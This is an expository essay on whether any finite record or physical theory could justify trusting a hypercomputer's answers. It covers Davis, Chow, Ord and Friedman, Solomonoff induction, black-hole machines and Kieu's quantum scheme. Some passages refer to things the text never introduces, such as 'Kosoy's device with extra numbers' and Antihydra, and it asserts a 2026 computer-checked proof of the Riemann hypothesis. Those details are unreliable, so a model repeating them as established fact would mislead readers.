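An observer with a single device has little evidence about it except its record. Martin Davis argued that a record of correct answers can't justify trusting a hypercomputer. His argument would apply even to a device with thousands of checked answers and no mistakes, although people trust thermometers and calculators on similar evidence.

### Davis's argument from finite data

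Davis never claimed that such a device is impossible. His 1958 remark about extraterrestrial visitors left the possibility open, and Davis (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, still grants that an unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable. The objection is about what we could learn from its output. Davis (2006), in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, imagines the unveiling of the first working hypercomputer, which prints a sequence of numbers that its engineers guarantee to be uncomputable. The argument then runs like this:

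1. However long the device runs, we see only finitely many of its outputs.
2. Every finite list of outputs is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences and infinitely many uncomputable ones.
3. The outputs we have seen are therefore always compatible with the device being an ordinary computer.
4. So no record can show that the device is a hypercomputer.

The second premise is easy to confirm. A program that stores the record can extend it to a computable infinite sequence, and endless coin tosses will almost certainly extend it to an uncomputable one.

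This premise also implies that no finite record can show that a device is not a hypercomputer. The claim that it is a halting oracle is easier to refute, because a single program that halts after the device said "never halts" is enough.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. A record can be compatible with two hypotheses and still make one of them much more probable. A thousand heads in a row are compatible with a fair coin, but anyone who saw them would stop believing the coin was fair. Davis is more careful than step 4. He says only that assuring ourselves about an alleged hypercomputer would be "fraught with difficulty", and that this counts against the device's usefulness, not its possibility.

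### Ordinary computers face the same objection

Davis's critique of hypercomputation set off a long discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics email list in February and March 2004. In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2004) reports that Davis quotes the logician Dana Scott as making essentially the same argument, that a finite set of finite measurements can't verify that a machine solves the halting problem. Chow likes the argument but worries that it proves too much, because it also seems to show that we can't know that an ordinary computer multiplies.

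Let Twist(*a*, *b*) be *a* · *b* when *a* has at most a billion digits. For longer *a*, let it be *a* · *b* if program number *a* halts and 0 if it doesn't. No computer can calculate Twist in general, because its values would settle the halting problem for all but finitely many programs. Yet every multiplication anyone has checked on a laptop with numbers of up to a billion digits fits Twist as well as it fits multiplication. By steps 1 to 4, nobody could know that the laptop isn't a hypercomputer that calculates Twist.

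Chow adds that even counting the marbles in a jar depends on assumptions, such as that no marbles are entering or leaving and that a second count would give the same number. Since finite observations also depend on theory, critics of hypercomputers need to explain why they accept the assumptions behind a laptop but not those behind a hypercomputer.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose device with extra numbers passes every consistency check, answers this objection. To test the hypothesis that a laptop multiplies correctly, an observer can work out more and more products independently and compare them with the laptop's. A wrong product eventually turns up if the hypothesis is false, and the observer's confidence can keep rising towards certainty if it is true. The theorem of Kelly and Schulte implies that no series of computable tests does this for the hypothesis that a device is a plain halting oracle.

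This is a real difference, but it only concerns the long run. After any given number of checks, the next product could be wrong, just as the next halting answer could. So the finite number of outputs, on which Davis's argument relies, doesn't separate the two cases. Ord made a similar point to Davis on 14 March, saying that the trouble is that we can't trace the computation by hand. An observer with enough paper can work out any particular product without the laptop, but for some true answers of "never halts", the observer has no other way to find out.

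Kosoy's answer also doesn't apply to a device that gives the halting step as a complete number, because the hypothesis about such a device is as testable in the limit as the one about the laptop.

### A thousand years without an error

A day after raising the objection, Chow decided that the real issue was verification and proposed the Finite Verification Thesis. It holds that a computation that can be verified by finite observations with finite resources gives a kind of certainty that no other computation can. A product calculated on a laptop qualifies because somebody can check it, but a bare answer of "never halts" does not.

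The philosopher Toby Ord saw no reason to accept this. In *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, Ord (2004) imagines a machine that uses some infinite process to answer halting questions and prints the answers on paper. In his scenario, people have used it for 1,000 years, and the most powerful classical computers have never found an error. Ord asks whether Chow would simply refuse to accept its answers.

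Chow replied on 19 February by distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation. If a computer works at 0, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius, it is reasonable to expect it to work at 30 but rash to expect it to work at 120. An account of hypercomputation that relied only on untested cases might convince Chow, but one that relied on untestable cases would not.

The 1,000-year record contains only questions that people managed to answer in some other way, but the owners want to use the machine on questions they can't answer. A longer record wouldn't fix this, because every new entry would also be a question that people could answer without the machine.

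Some answers that seem untestable can be tested later, though nobody can say in advance which ones. If the machine had been asked in 2004 about the program that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, its answer of "never halts" would have gone unchecked for 22 years, until the computer-checked proof of November 2026 confirmed it. A record in which hard answers keep being confirmed decades later is better evidence than one that contains only questions the testers could already answer.

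In March, the philosopher Neil Tennant went further, suggesting that if nobody could ever know that a device is a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one. Chow mostly sided with Davis but wouldn't go that far. Scientific theories also cover infinitely many cases, and after enough varied tests people say they know the theories are true. Jones (2004), in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation*, compares the claim to special relativity and says it is easy to see how it might be falsified. That is correct for the claim that the device is a halting oracle, but not for the bare claim that it computes something uncomputable, which no finite record could contradict.

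### A device for small machines only

The logician Harvey Friedman tried to make the problem finite by imagining a box, left by "hyperaliens", that answers halting questions only for Turing machines with up to about 100 instructions. There are finitely many such machines, so an ordinary program could in principle store all the right answers, which makes the box's task computable.

Davis agreed that the usual conceptual problems of hypercomputation don't arise for this box. But a machine of about that size can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and he asked whether anyone would have proved the conjecture if the box reported that the search never halts. Friedman (2004), in *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, replies that, after suitable experiments on the box, its answer would be less convincing than one would hope for from a proof but more convincing than anything in science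 and engineering outside mathematics.

The difficulty is that the observer can't tell whether the box contains the right table of answers or one with a mistake in it. The right table exists, and a laptop could read it out, so the difficulty doesn't come from Davis's second premise, about computable and uncomputable sequences. Chow illustrates this with a machine that searches for a contradiction in a strong set theory. The machine is small enough to write down, but nobody knows how to verify the box's answer about it.

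Chow then added a second group of visitors to the story, who warn us that the hyperaliens are charlatans who have monitored our mathematics and stored the right answer to every question we can check. The second group offers us an ordinary computer 10<sup>100</sup> times as powerful as ours instead. Chow sees no real difference between believing one group and believing the other.

Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, calls this suspicion paranoia but accepts that refuting it is the big problem. The proposed remedy, choosing the test questions at random, works well against stored answers. Suppose the charlatans have stored half of the possible test answers and their box guesses the rest. The box then gets each random question right with probability 3/4, and gets 40 in a row right about once in 100,000 attempts.

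Asking random questions doesn't help expose a box that calculates its answers. A faster ordinary computer could work out anything the observer can check with an ordinary computer. The box could run each program for a very long time, search for proofs, and output "never halts" if it found nothing. It might be wrong only about programs that halt far too late for the observer to check.

Friedman also suggested asking the second visitors to name a machine that the box gets wrong. That is a fair request, but they may know that the box is unreliable without being able to show it. If the box wrongly says that a machine never halts, they need to supply a halting run, or a proof that it halts, that is short enough for us to check.

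In reply, Chow conceded that random checks can expose impostors when the question has a time limit, such as whether a machine halts within 10<sup>100</sup> steps. For questions without a time limit, Chow doubted that any finite certificate could let a verifier catch impostors with high probability, and was right about a single untrusted device. Lin's 2025 games come close to what Chow thought impossible, but they need two separated devices and a kind of entanglement that may not exist.

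### Forty questions and a trillion to one

Bayesian reasoning quantifies the disagreement. The observer gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to its probability, then after each answer multiplies every weight by the probability of that answer under its hypothesis.

Suppose an observer considers only three hypotheses:

- **Oracle.** The device is a halting oracle. Its weight is 1.
- **Guesser.** The device tosses a fair coin for each question. This is a trillion times as probable, so its weight is 10<sup>12</sup>.
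- **Right wherever we can check.** The device is right about everything the observer will be able to check and unreliable about the rest. Its weight is 1,000.

The observer asks questions whose answers are easy to check, each about a new program that is equally likely to halt or not. The device gets them all right. The oracle was certain to do so, and the guesser had a chance of 1/2 each time:

| Right answers | Oracle | Guesser | Right wherever we can check | Probability of the oracle |
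|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,001,001 |
| 20 | 1 | 953,674 | 1,000 | about 1 in 955,000 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.91 | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,002 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.0000009 | 1,000 | about 1 in 1,001 |

Forty correct answers are enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one, because 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 trillion. They raise the probability that the machine is an oracle by a factor of nearly a billion. A million more would leave that probability almost unchanged, at 1 in 1,001, because the remaining rival explanation also predicts that every answer will be correct.

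A record of correct answers can therefore support the device, and Davis is wrong if he claims otherwise. But the kind of question in the record limits the evidence, so Ord is wrong if he claims that a long enough record must settle the matter.

The computer engineer Hal Finney later suggested a less sinister explanation. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), he supposes that P = NP and that the visitors have a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their box would pass any test that relies on checking its solutions, and P = NP is easier to believe than a halting oracle. A reply in the same thread proposes testing the box on random hard problems built around known solutions, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. But if P = NP, a fast program could also find these routes, so we couldn't use the test to distinguish the two hypotheses. Finney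 notes that a box that solved every problem we gave it would probably be worth the money either way, which is a reasonable reply to Davis's remark about usefulness.

Ord's thousand years can provide stronger evidence than the table suggests if the rival's mistakes eventually appear. Suppose computers keep improving and the observer divides the rival's weight of 1,000 according to the year in which its first mistake would appear. Year *n* gets a share of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), so half the weight goes to year 1, a sixth to year 2, and a twelfth to year 3. Each year without a mistake removes that year's share, leaving a fraction 1/(*N* + 1) after *N* years. After 999 years, the rival's weight has fallen from 1,000 to 1, the same as the oracle's.

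This result depends on how the observer divides the weight, and the division above favours the device. A box that runs each program for 10↑↑10 steps and then outputs "never halts" if the program is still running is easy to describe, so an observer who prefers simple hypotheses can't give it a negligible share. A thousand years of checking wouldn't reduce that share, and no amount of checking would ever reduce the share of Kosoy's device with extra numbers.

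Taranovsky (2004), in *Re: On Hypercomputation*, describes the kind of record that would do best under this analysis. Its answers resolve many outstanding questions, such as the Riemann hypothesis, in ways that fit together, and people can follow most of the proofs. Each answer counts against every rival that would probably have got it wrong. The answer on the Riemann hypothesis would count for little, because most mathematicians already expect the hypothesis to be true and a clever guesser would say that a program searching for a counterexample never halts.

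### Whether Solomonoff induction could accept an oracle

The table used a nonzero starting weight for the oracle, but Solomonoff induction, an influential theory of inductive reasoning that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives it zero. The theory covers every computable way of predicting a stream of observations. A predictor whose program is *L* bits long starts with a weight of about 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so shorter programs get more weight, and Bayes' rule then updates the weights as observations come in. A halting oracle has no program, so "this is a halting oracle" isn't among the hypotheses and has zero weight. Bayesian updating multiplies the weights, so no number of correct answers can raise the oracle's weight above zero.

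In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens who offer to sell boxes that answer one halting question per hour. The aliens provide a free sample, and scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. People are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. The AI uses Solomonoff's rule, so it assigns zero probability to a halting oracle and attributes the sample's success to chance. Dai concludes that the rule doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction, because enough evidence could persuade people that uncomputable phenomena exist.

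The AI in the story isn't applying Solomonoff induction quite correctly. The rule would not treat 40 right answers as luck, because computable hypotheses, such as the box being a fast ordinary computer, explain them much better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, defended Solomonoff's rule in a discussion that began with Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. In his view, the rule is meant to predict as well as any computable reasoner, including one who believes in halting oracles, and doesn't assume that the universe is computable. Suppose we score a predictor by its total surprise, where an event to which it gave probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup> adds *k* bits. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable predictor with weight 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the length of the predictor's program in bits. The mixture therefore gives any series of events at least 2<sup>−*L*</sup>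 times the probability that the predictor gives it, so its total surprise is at most *L* bits higher, however long the series. If a scientist's whole way of reasoning about the box fits into a program of a billion bits, the mixture's total surprise never exceeds the scientist's by more than a billion bits.

A comment quoted from *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, a page on the website LessWrong, varies the aliens' offer by replacing the box with a sheet of paper. The aliens say the sheet lists the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. People verify the first few digits, and a few more over the next generations. Omega's digits have no pattern that a program could use, so the commenter argues that Solomonoff induction would give each new digit on the sheet a 50% chance of being right, however many had been verified.

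That would be true of someone who had never seen the sheet, but for someone who has, "each verified digit matches the sheet" is a very simple computable rule. Suppose the odds against this rule, relative to coin tosses, start at 2<sup>20</sup> to 1. After 40 matches the odds are 2<sup>20</sup> to 1 in its favour, and the chance that the next digit will differ is about one in two million.

Solomonoff induction can learn to predict that whenever somebody checks one of the device's answers, the check will confirm it. It can do this without any hypothesis about halting oracles. It does not predict whether answers that nobody will ever check are correct, because their correctness leads to no observation.

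Dai agreed at first that belief in uncomputable physics wouldn't help a human predict better, but then found bets on which it would. In one, the sequence consists of long runs of 1s separated by single 0s, and the lengths of the runs are busy beaver values, which grow faster than any computable function. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2<sup>−100</sup> whatever happens, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0. A person who knows how the sequence works always bets on 1 after the first few rounds. Solomonoff's mixture keeps giving a small probability to a 0 at positions that are easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run, so it bets on 0 there and gives up 2<sup>−100</sup> each time. These losses never stop, so the person's lead grows without limit. Yudkowsky's bound doesn't rule this out, because the person reasons from a description of the sequence that no program can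 turn into probabilities.

Giving a halting oracle zero probability does little harm if an observer only wants to predict future checks, but it is a fault if the observer wants to know whether Antihydra halts, because it rules out in advance the explanation under which the device's answer would be informative. Finney accepted that the zero probability counts against Solomonoff's rule as a foundation for reasoning about all possible universes, unless we are certain that halting oracles can't exist.

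Dai points out that adding stronger hypotheses only moves the problem to stronger devices. A rule that includes every machine with a halting oracle gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for those machines. Dai also tried weighting hypotheses by the length of their description in set theory. That rule allows for halting oracles, but still gives zero probability to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory.

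*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a later list of Dai's, adds an argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that this phrase can't describe". For any rule that assigns probabilities to whole numbers, there is a smallest number to which it gives less than 1/(3↑↑↑3). That description is short, so a rule that favours everything with a short description should have given the number a higher probability. One reply is that the description doesn't count when the rule is Solomonoff's, because no program can use it to find the number. Dai asks how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let somebody build a device that prints it.

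An observer limited to ordinary computation faces a further problem. Solomonoff's rule is not computable, so the AI in Dai's story could at best approximate it. Leike and Hutter (2015) measure how far the rule is from being computable in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, shows that the limits on computable learners matter even when every hypothesis is computable. A Bayesian who ignores computing costs becomes arbitrarily confident in the true pattern if that pattern had some weight at the start. A computable Bayesian can learn to predict any class of patterns that some other computable learner can predict, but in general can't also become highly confident in those predictions. The observer may therefore predict every later check correctly without ever becoming highly confident about the next one.

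### Chow's puzzle

In the message that started the exchange, Chow set a puzzle about an answer that nobody can check. You ask the device about a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom, which asserts that a certain enormous infinite set exists. If this theory is consistent, ZFC can't prove that it is. The device answers that the search never halts. Chow offers three ways to interpret this:

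- **a.** You should become more confident that the theory is consistent, because the device has computed the answer for you.
- **b.** You should become more confident in the device, because you already believed that the theory was consistent and the device agreed.
- **c.** You have learned nothing about either.

Bayes's rule shows that each can be right, depending on what the observer believed before. Suppose the observer is 90% sure that the theory is consistent, and that this is independent of whether the device is an oracle. If it isn't an oracle, suppose that it either tosses a coin or says "never halts" by default, as a fast computer would after finding no contradiction. The observer's confidence changes as follows:

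| Confidence in the device before | If not an oracle, it ... | Consistency after | Device after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | tosses a coin | 90.02% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | says "never halts" | 90.01% | 0.09% |
| 50% | tosses a coin | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| 50% | says "never halts" | 94.7% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% | tosses a coin | 99.99% | 99.94% |
| 99.9% | says "never halts" | 99.99% | 99.89% |

An observer who already trusts the device should choose *a*. For one who barely trusts it, *c* is nearly right, because they have learned almost nothing about the theory. *b* is right only if the alternative to a real oracle is a device that might have answered differently. If the alternative is a computer that says "never halts" by default, hearing "never halts" slightly lowers confidence in the device, because an oracle had only a 90% chance of giving that answer, while the computer was certain to give it.

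Chow was suspicious of *a*. In a message the next day, Chow imagined a physical theory which predicts that an experiment will show 1 if ZFC is consistent and 0 if it isn't. If the experiment shows 1, ZFC may be consistent, or it may be inconsistent and the experiment has refuted the physical theory. The second possibility is the remaining doubt in the table's third column. With 99.9% confidence in the device and 90% in ZFC, its probability is roughly 0.1% of 10%, or 1 in 10,000.

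We can make the number smaller only by trusting the device or the set theory more, and that trust has to come from another source. This is why Chow's complaint about the word "compute" is fair. The word suggests the confidence we have in an ordinary calculation, which somebody else can repeat, but the case for the device's answer about the large cardinal is at most as strong as the case for believing the device.

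If the device had answered "halts", the observer could have asked it for the proof of a contradiction, symbol by symbol, and given that proof to an ordinary proof checker. If the checker accepted it, the theory would be inconsistent whether or not the device was an oracle.

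## Whether knowing how the device works earns trust

People trust a laptop's answer to a sum even if nobody has checked it, partly because of the laptop's record and partly because they know how laptops work. If a physical theory explained a hypercomputer equally well, the observer might have grounds to believe the answers that no test can check.

### Algorithms and devices

In November 1998, Joe Shipman claimed on the Foundations of Mathematics email list that Church's thesis is a statement about physics, because somebody might discover how to build a halting oracle. Vorobey (1998), in *Church's thesis and complexity*, asked how anyone could prove that such a device is always right. Shipman answered that we would prove it the same way we prove that an ordinary computer is right, from a physical theory stated mathematically. Physicists would need a theory in which experiments can produce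 the values of an uncomputable function. If the theory passed the usual tests of a physical theory, they could derive from it that a particular apparatus computes that function.

Vorobey (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, objected that we prove things about algorithms, not about devices, and that such proofs never mention electrons. In a later message Vorobey divided trust in a computer into three stages:

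1. We see the device as a physical version of an abstract model of computing, for example by deciding which voltages stand for 0 and which for 1.
2. We prove mathematically that the model computes the function we want.
3. Physics and experiment give us reason to believe that the device follows the model.

Only stage 2 brings mathematical certainty. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium chip gave about 1.3337 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, when the correct answer is about 1.3338. Vorobey points out that nobody wondered whether the chip was right and the mathematicians were dividing wrongly.

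Shipman (1998) accepted the distinction in *Church-Turing hypothesis* but denied that it separates the two kinds of machine. When a computer reports that an enormous number is prime, nobody can repeat the calculation by hand. We believe the report because the computer has always worked before and we have a theory of why it carries out the algorithm.

Vorobey's stages do not exclude a hypercomputer. A computer that runs a program for an infinite time and turns on a lamp if the program halts is an abstract model, and the proof that the lamp comes on exactly when the program halts takes one line. Kanovei (1998), in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, asked for both a full mathematical description of the device and a proof that it solves the halting problem, perhaps with probability 1 − 2<sup>−1000</sup>. If a device had no such description, Kanovei left it to natural science to find out what was going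 on, including whether extraterrestrials had faked it.

The dispute is therefore about stage 3, where the laptop has an advantage. Other computers, or a patient person with a pencil, could show that the Pentium was wrong. If a hypercomputer wrongly answers "never halts" about a program that halts after 10↑↑10 steps, no physical computer will ever run long enough to show the error. We would have to rely on the theory instead of a second calculation.

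### The objection from infinite precision

Davis thought that no theory could justify trusting such a device. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* (Cooper, 2009) quotes his claim that a usable hypercomputer would need a revolutionary new physical theory, and that the limits of measurement would make this theory impossible to verify. According to *In Memory of Martin Davis* (2024), he was criticizing the many designs that rely on real numbers of full precision, which no scientific observation can provide.

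Suppose a theory implies that the length of a rod, in metres, is a binary fraction whose *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* halts and 0 if it doesn't. To read the answer for program 33, an observer has to measure the rod to within about the width of an atom. The digit for program 116 corresponds to a distance shorter than the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10<sup>−35</sup> metres, where physicists expect the ordinary notion of length to stop applying.

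A second rod could have a length that matches the first for 116 digits and has only zeros after that. A computer could print that length, and no measurement could distinguish the two rods. *Incomputability at the foundations of physics* (Costa, 2013) quotes a passage in which Karl Popper makes the general point that if two theories differ by less than our instruments can detect, experiments can't decide between them until the instruments improve.

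Shipman (2000) answers part of this in *physical computability*, noting that ZFC leaves some digit of any such sequence undecided and that this digit has a finite position. An experiment could therefore reveal a new mathematical fact without infinite precision. But the digit may be too far along to measure. The smallest known machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle has 549 states, and there are about 2<sup>12,000</sup> machines of that size. If the rod lists them one by one, the undecided digit could be near position 2<sup>12,000</sup>. Chaitin's omega encodes the same information in far fewer digits, but the observer would still need about 12,000 of them.

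Counting does not avoid the problem. Shipman suggested measuring the ratio of two radioactive half-lives by counting decays, but conceded that each further digit multiplies the time required. The statistical error shrinks with the square root of the count, so each extra binary digit takes four times as many decays. Measuring 83 binary digits would take about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms, roughly as many as the Earth contains.

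Toby Ord found the objection less convincing. He asked Chow whether he would still reject a machine's answers if physics had been stable for 1,000 years and explained how the machine worked. In a reply to Davis a month later, Ord treated the limits of measurement as an open question. Anyone who denies that physics allows hypercomputation is committed to precise claims about what we can measure, and Ord thought those claims were worth working out.

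Ord is right that we sometimes accept an exact claim on finite evidence. Experiments show that the charges of the proton and the electron cancel to about 21 decimal places, and most physicists believe they cancel exactly. But exact equality is a simple hypothesis with theoretical reasons behind it. We would need equally good reasons to expect the halting problem to appear in the length of a metal rod, and nobody has suggested any.

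Cooper grants that Davis may be right in principle, but hopes that a better understanding of how natural processes compute will change this. He compares hypercomputers to horses, which people domesticated five or six thousand years ago without knowing how horses work. The comparison supports using a device before we understand it, but it doesn't help with trust, because a rider can see where the horse has gone, and we can't check the device's answers so directly. Cooper also describes a circularity he calls Davis' Paradox: hypercomputation needs a source rich in information, but producing such a source seems to require hypercomputation.

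### Oracles in nature

The rod is one of a family of designs in which an ordinary computer uses a natural source to get information it could not calculate. Even if engineers built such a device, it seems they could never establish that it computes an uncomputable function. Philosophers of computing call this the verification problem.

For one kind of source, we can learn from a theory what we could not learn by inspecting the bits. Suppose the computer records radioactive decays as an endless string of 0s and 1s. If quantum theory is right that these are independent coin tosses, the string is uncomputable with probability one, like the answers of the coin-tossing box described earlier.

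But the string cannot be used to answer questions. In *Practical Intractability*, Nayebi (2012) explains this with the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's conditions for a physical process to count as usable computation. Among other things, a user must be able to choose which value to obtain, repeat the process, and define the function without referring to the process. A random source meets none of these three conditions. The observer therefore needs a theory that implies *which* function the source computes, and such a theory is much harder to support than the claim that the source computes something no Turing machine can.

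### Silence from a black hole

The relativistic proposal uses neither the rod nor the random source. Mark Hogarth, and later Gábor Etesi and István Németi, described how an observer might receive the result of an endless computation in a finite time. In Etesi and Németi's version, an ordinary computer orbits a large rotating black hole while the observer falls in. In some solutions of general relativity, any signal the computer sends, however late, reaches the observer before a certain moment on the observer's own clock. The computer runs the program and sends a signal only if the program halts, so if no signal has arrived by that moment, the program never halts.

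Davis mentioned this idea in 2004 as an example of the kind of astounding development it would take to change his mind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *can somebody explain this to me the computability* points out that the idea involves no infinitely precise measurement, unless running reliably forever amounts to the same thing.

The two answers again differ in whether they can be checked. A signal can carry the number of the step at which the program halted, which the idealized observer can check. The answer "never halts" is silence, which gives the observer nothing to check. Silence would also result if the computer broke down, the transmitter wore out or the detector burned up, so the observer can't tell a breakdown from that answer.

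In 1954 James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times, each time twice as fast, and asked whether it is on or off at the end. Paul Benacerraf replied that the switchings don't determine the lamp's state afterwards. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, applies this to a lamp that comes on only if a program halts. If the lamp is off at the end, we can conclude that the program never halts only if the whole run determined that state. The lamp could also be off because the connection broke during the run, in which case we learn nothing about whether the program halts.

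Müller concludes that no machine can carry out an infinite digital computation and deliver the result. He argues that any rule connecting the run to the final state would also make a machine that displays the digits of π one after another end up showing the last digit, which doesn't exist. This argument goes too far, because the rule could be limited to displays that eventually stop changing. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2008) defines the output of machines that complete infinite computations in roughly this way, which lets them solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, though not for machines of their own kind. Müller's condition still applies to the theory, which has to give the observer reason to believe that the connection held throughout an endless run.

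### The chance of lasting long enough

*Physics and metaphysics looks at computation* treats errors as unavoidable at every level of a physical machine, so that any realistic model of computation has to be probabilistic. Suppose the orbiting computer has a chance of only 10<sup>−20</sup> of breaking down at each step. It survives *N* steps with probability (1 − 10<sup>−20</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is very nearly e<sup>−*N*/10<sup>20</sup></sup>:

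| The program halts at step | Chance that the signal arrives |
|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 99% |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 90% |
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 37% |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.0045%, or about 1 in 22,000 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup> |

If a program halts at step 10<sup>21</sup>, the observer hears nothing in 99.995% of cases. Silence is good evidence that the program doesn't halt within the first 10<sup>18</sup> steps, but almost no evidence about whether it halts after step 10<sup>21</sup>. The observer could learn about as much by running the program on an ordinary computer for 10<sup>20</sup> steps, which would take roughly 3,000 years at a billion steps per second.

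Error correction improves this a great deal. Suppose three computers work side by side, compare results after every step, and repair whichever one disagrees. A step then goes wrong only when two fail at once, which has a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−40</sup> if they fail independently. A run of 10<sup>21</sup> steps is practically safe, but a run of 10<sup>41</sup> steps has only an e<sup>−30</sup> chance, or about 1 in 10 trillion, of finishing without such a failure. At any fixed failure rate above zero, the chance that an endless run avoids failure is zero.

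To have a real chance of lasting forever, the computer has to keep strengthening its protection so that the risks of all the steps add up to a small total. Suppose that *r* units of protection reduce the failure rate to 10<sup>−*r*</sup> per step, and that the computer uses 2*k* + 4 units while the step number has *k* digits. Fewer than 10<sup>*k*</sup> steps have *k* digits, so the risk over those steps is below 10<sup>−(*k*+4)</sup>. Over the endless run, the total risk is at most 10<sup>−5</sup> + 10<sup>−6</sup> + 10<sup>−7</sup> + ..., or about 1 in 90,000.

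The number of units the computer needs grows slowly at first, reaching only 48 at step 10<sup>21</sup>. But it never stops growing, and a run as long as the six-state record machine's would take more units than there are atoms in the observable universe. The computer needs unlimited memory in any case, because an ordinary computer with enough time can settle any run that stays within a fixed amount of memory.

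Error correction also assumes that the parts fail more or less independently. It can't protect against an event that destroys all of them at once, such as the whole apparatus falling into the black hole. Nayebi reports that Piccinini counts relativistic machines as genuine hypercomputers in principle, but doubts that anyone could build one or that it would be reliable.

The observer might ask the computer to send regular reports that it is still running. But a detector of finite size can record only finitely many reports, so the last one confirms the run only up to some finite step, after which the detector records nothing.

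Testing the device on programs that halt late is a more useful precaution. A program that counts to 10<sup>21</sup> and stops should produce a signal, and if it rarely does, the observer has discovered the failure rate. The observer knows how the device works, so they need not suspect that it has simply stored the answer. These tests still cover only runs up to some length.

### Kieu's quantum scheme

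The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a device that doesn't have to run forever, for Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can do this for every equation, building largely on work by Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof also shows how to turn any program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts.

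Kieu's idea is to build a quantum system whose possible states correspond to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, or to lists of them if there are several unknowns. To get the energy of a state, put its number into the equation and square the result. Here are two equations simple enough to solve by hand:

| State *n* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for *n*² − 9 = 0 | 81 | 64 | 25 | 0 | 49 | 256 |
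| Energy for *n*² − 7 = 0 | 49 | 36 | 9 | 4 | 81 | 324 |

No energy is below zero, so the equation has a solution exactly when the lowest energy is zero. The observer starts with a simpler system in its lowest state and gradually changes it into the system for the equation. The adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics implies that the system very probably ends in the new lowest state if the change is slow enough. The observer reads off the number and puts it into the equation. In both examples the number is 3, which solves *n*² − 9 = 0 but not *n*² − 7 = 0, so the second equation has no solution.

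Anyone can check a solution. The answer "no solution", which corresponds to "never halts", can be trusted only if the system really ended in its lowest state. If the system for *n*² − 9 = 0 ended in state 4 instead, the observer would wrongly conclude that the equation has no solution, so a failure would look like the answer "never halts", as it does with the black hole.

The difficulty is knowing how slow is slow enough. Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, had argued that analogue devices in general face this kind of difficulty. As Nayebi recounts the argument, nobody can design such a device to be right about the first *J* programs without knowing a bound on how late any of them halts. Anyone who knows that bound doesn't need the device, because a program still running past it will never halt.

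Kieu thought that Gandy's idea of an analogue machine was too narrow to cover a quantum device, and offered a criterion for recognizing the lowest state without any bound:

1. Choose a duration *T* for the change, carry out the process many times, and record how often each number appears.
2. If one number appears more than half the time, it belongs to the lowest state.
3. If none does, double *T* and start again.

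The criterion also requires a starting state in which no number has a probability above one half. Given such a state, the adiabatic theorem guarantees that the probability of the lowest state will eventually exceed one half, but it doesn't rule out another state doing so first.

In 2006 the mathematician Warren Smith published three counterexamples, each a small quantum system in which a state other than the lowest (a "decoy") ends up with nearly all the probability. This can happen when the two lowest energies come very close together during the change, because the system then tends to jump from the lower to the higher unless the change is extremely slow. As a simplified example, suppose the system jumps with probability e<sup>−*T*/1,000,000</sup> and nothing else goes wrong once *T* reaches 1,000. At *T* = 1,000 the decoy appears 99.9% of the time, so the observer stops and accepts it.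 The true lowest state's probability passes one half only when *T* exceeds about 693,000.

Kieu replied the same year. Smith had kept only finitely many of the infinitely many states, and Kieu argued that this cut produced the decoys, since they were sensitive to how it was made. He added that a suitable choice of one parameter would also remove them, and maintained that the criterion should hold under certain conditions.

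Even if Kieu was right about Smith's examples, the scheme can't work for every equation. The forces in the starting system push the state towards higher numbers only at a limited rate, so for any given *T* a computer can ignore all numbers above a limit that it can calculate. An ordinary computer can therefore work out the probability of each number as accurately as we like. If some computable way of choosing the parameters made the criterion succeed for every equation, the computer could carry out all three steps without a quantum system and solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So however a computer chooses the parameters, the criterion gives a wrong answer or none for some equations, and the observer has no general way of knowing which.

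### What a theory adds to testing

A record of correct answers can't distinguish a halting oracle from a device that is right only where people can check. A good theory of how the device works gives the observer evidence that doesn't come from its answers. Physicists have tested general relativity on planets and clocks, which have nothing to do with halting questions. Observers who built the apparatus also know that it contains no table of stored answers. They know which parts could fail and can test those parts separately, as with the programs that halt late.

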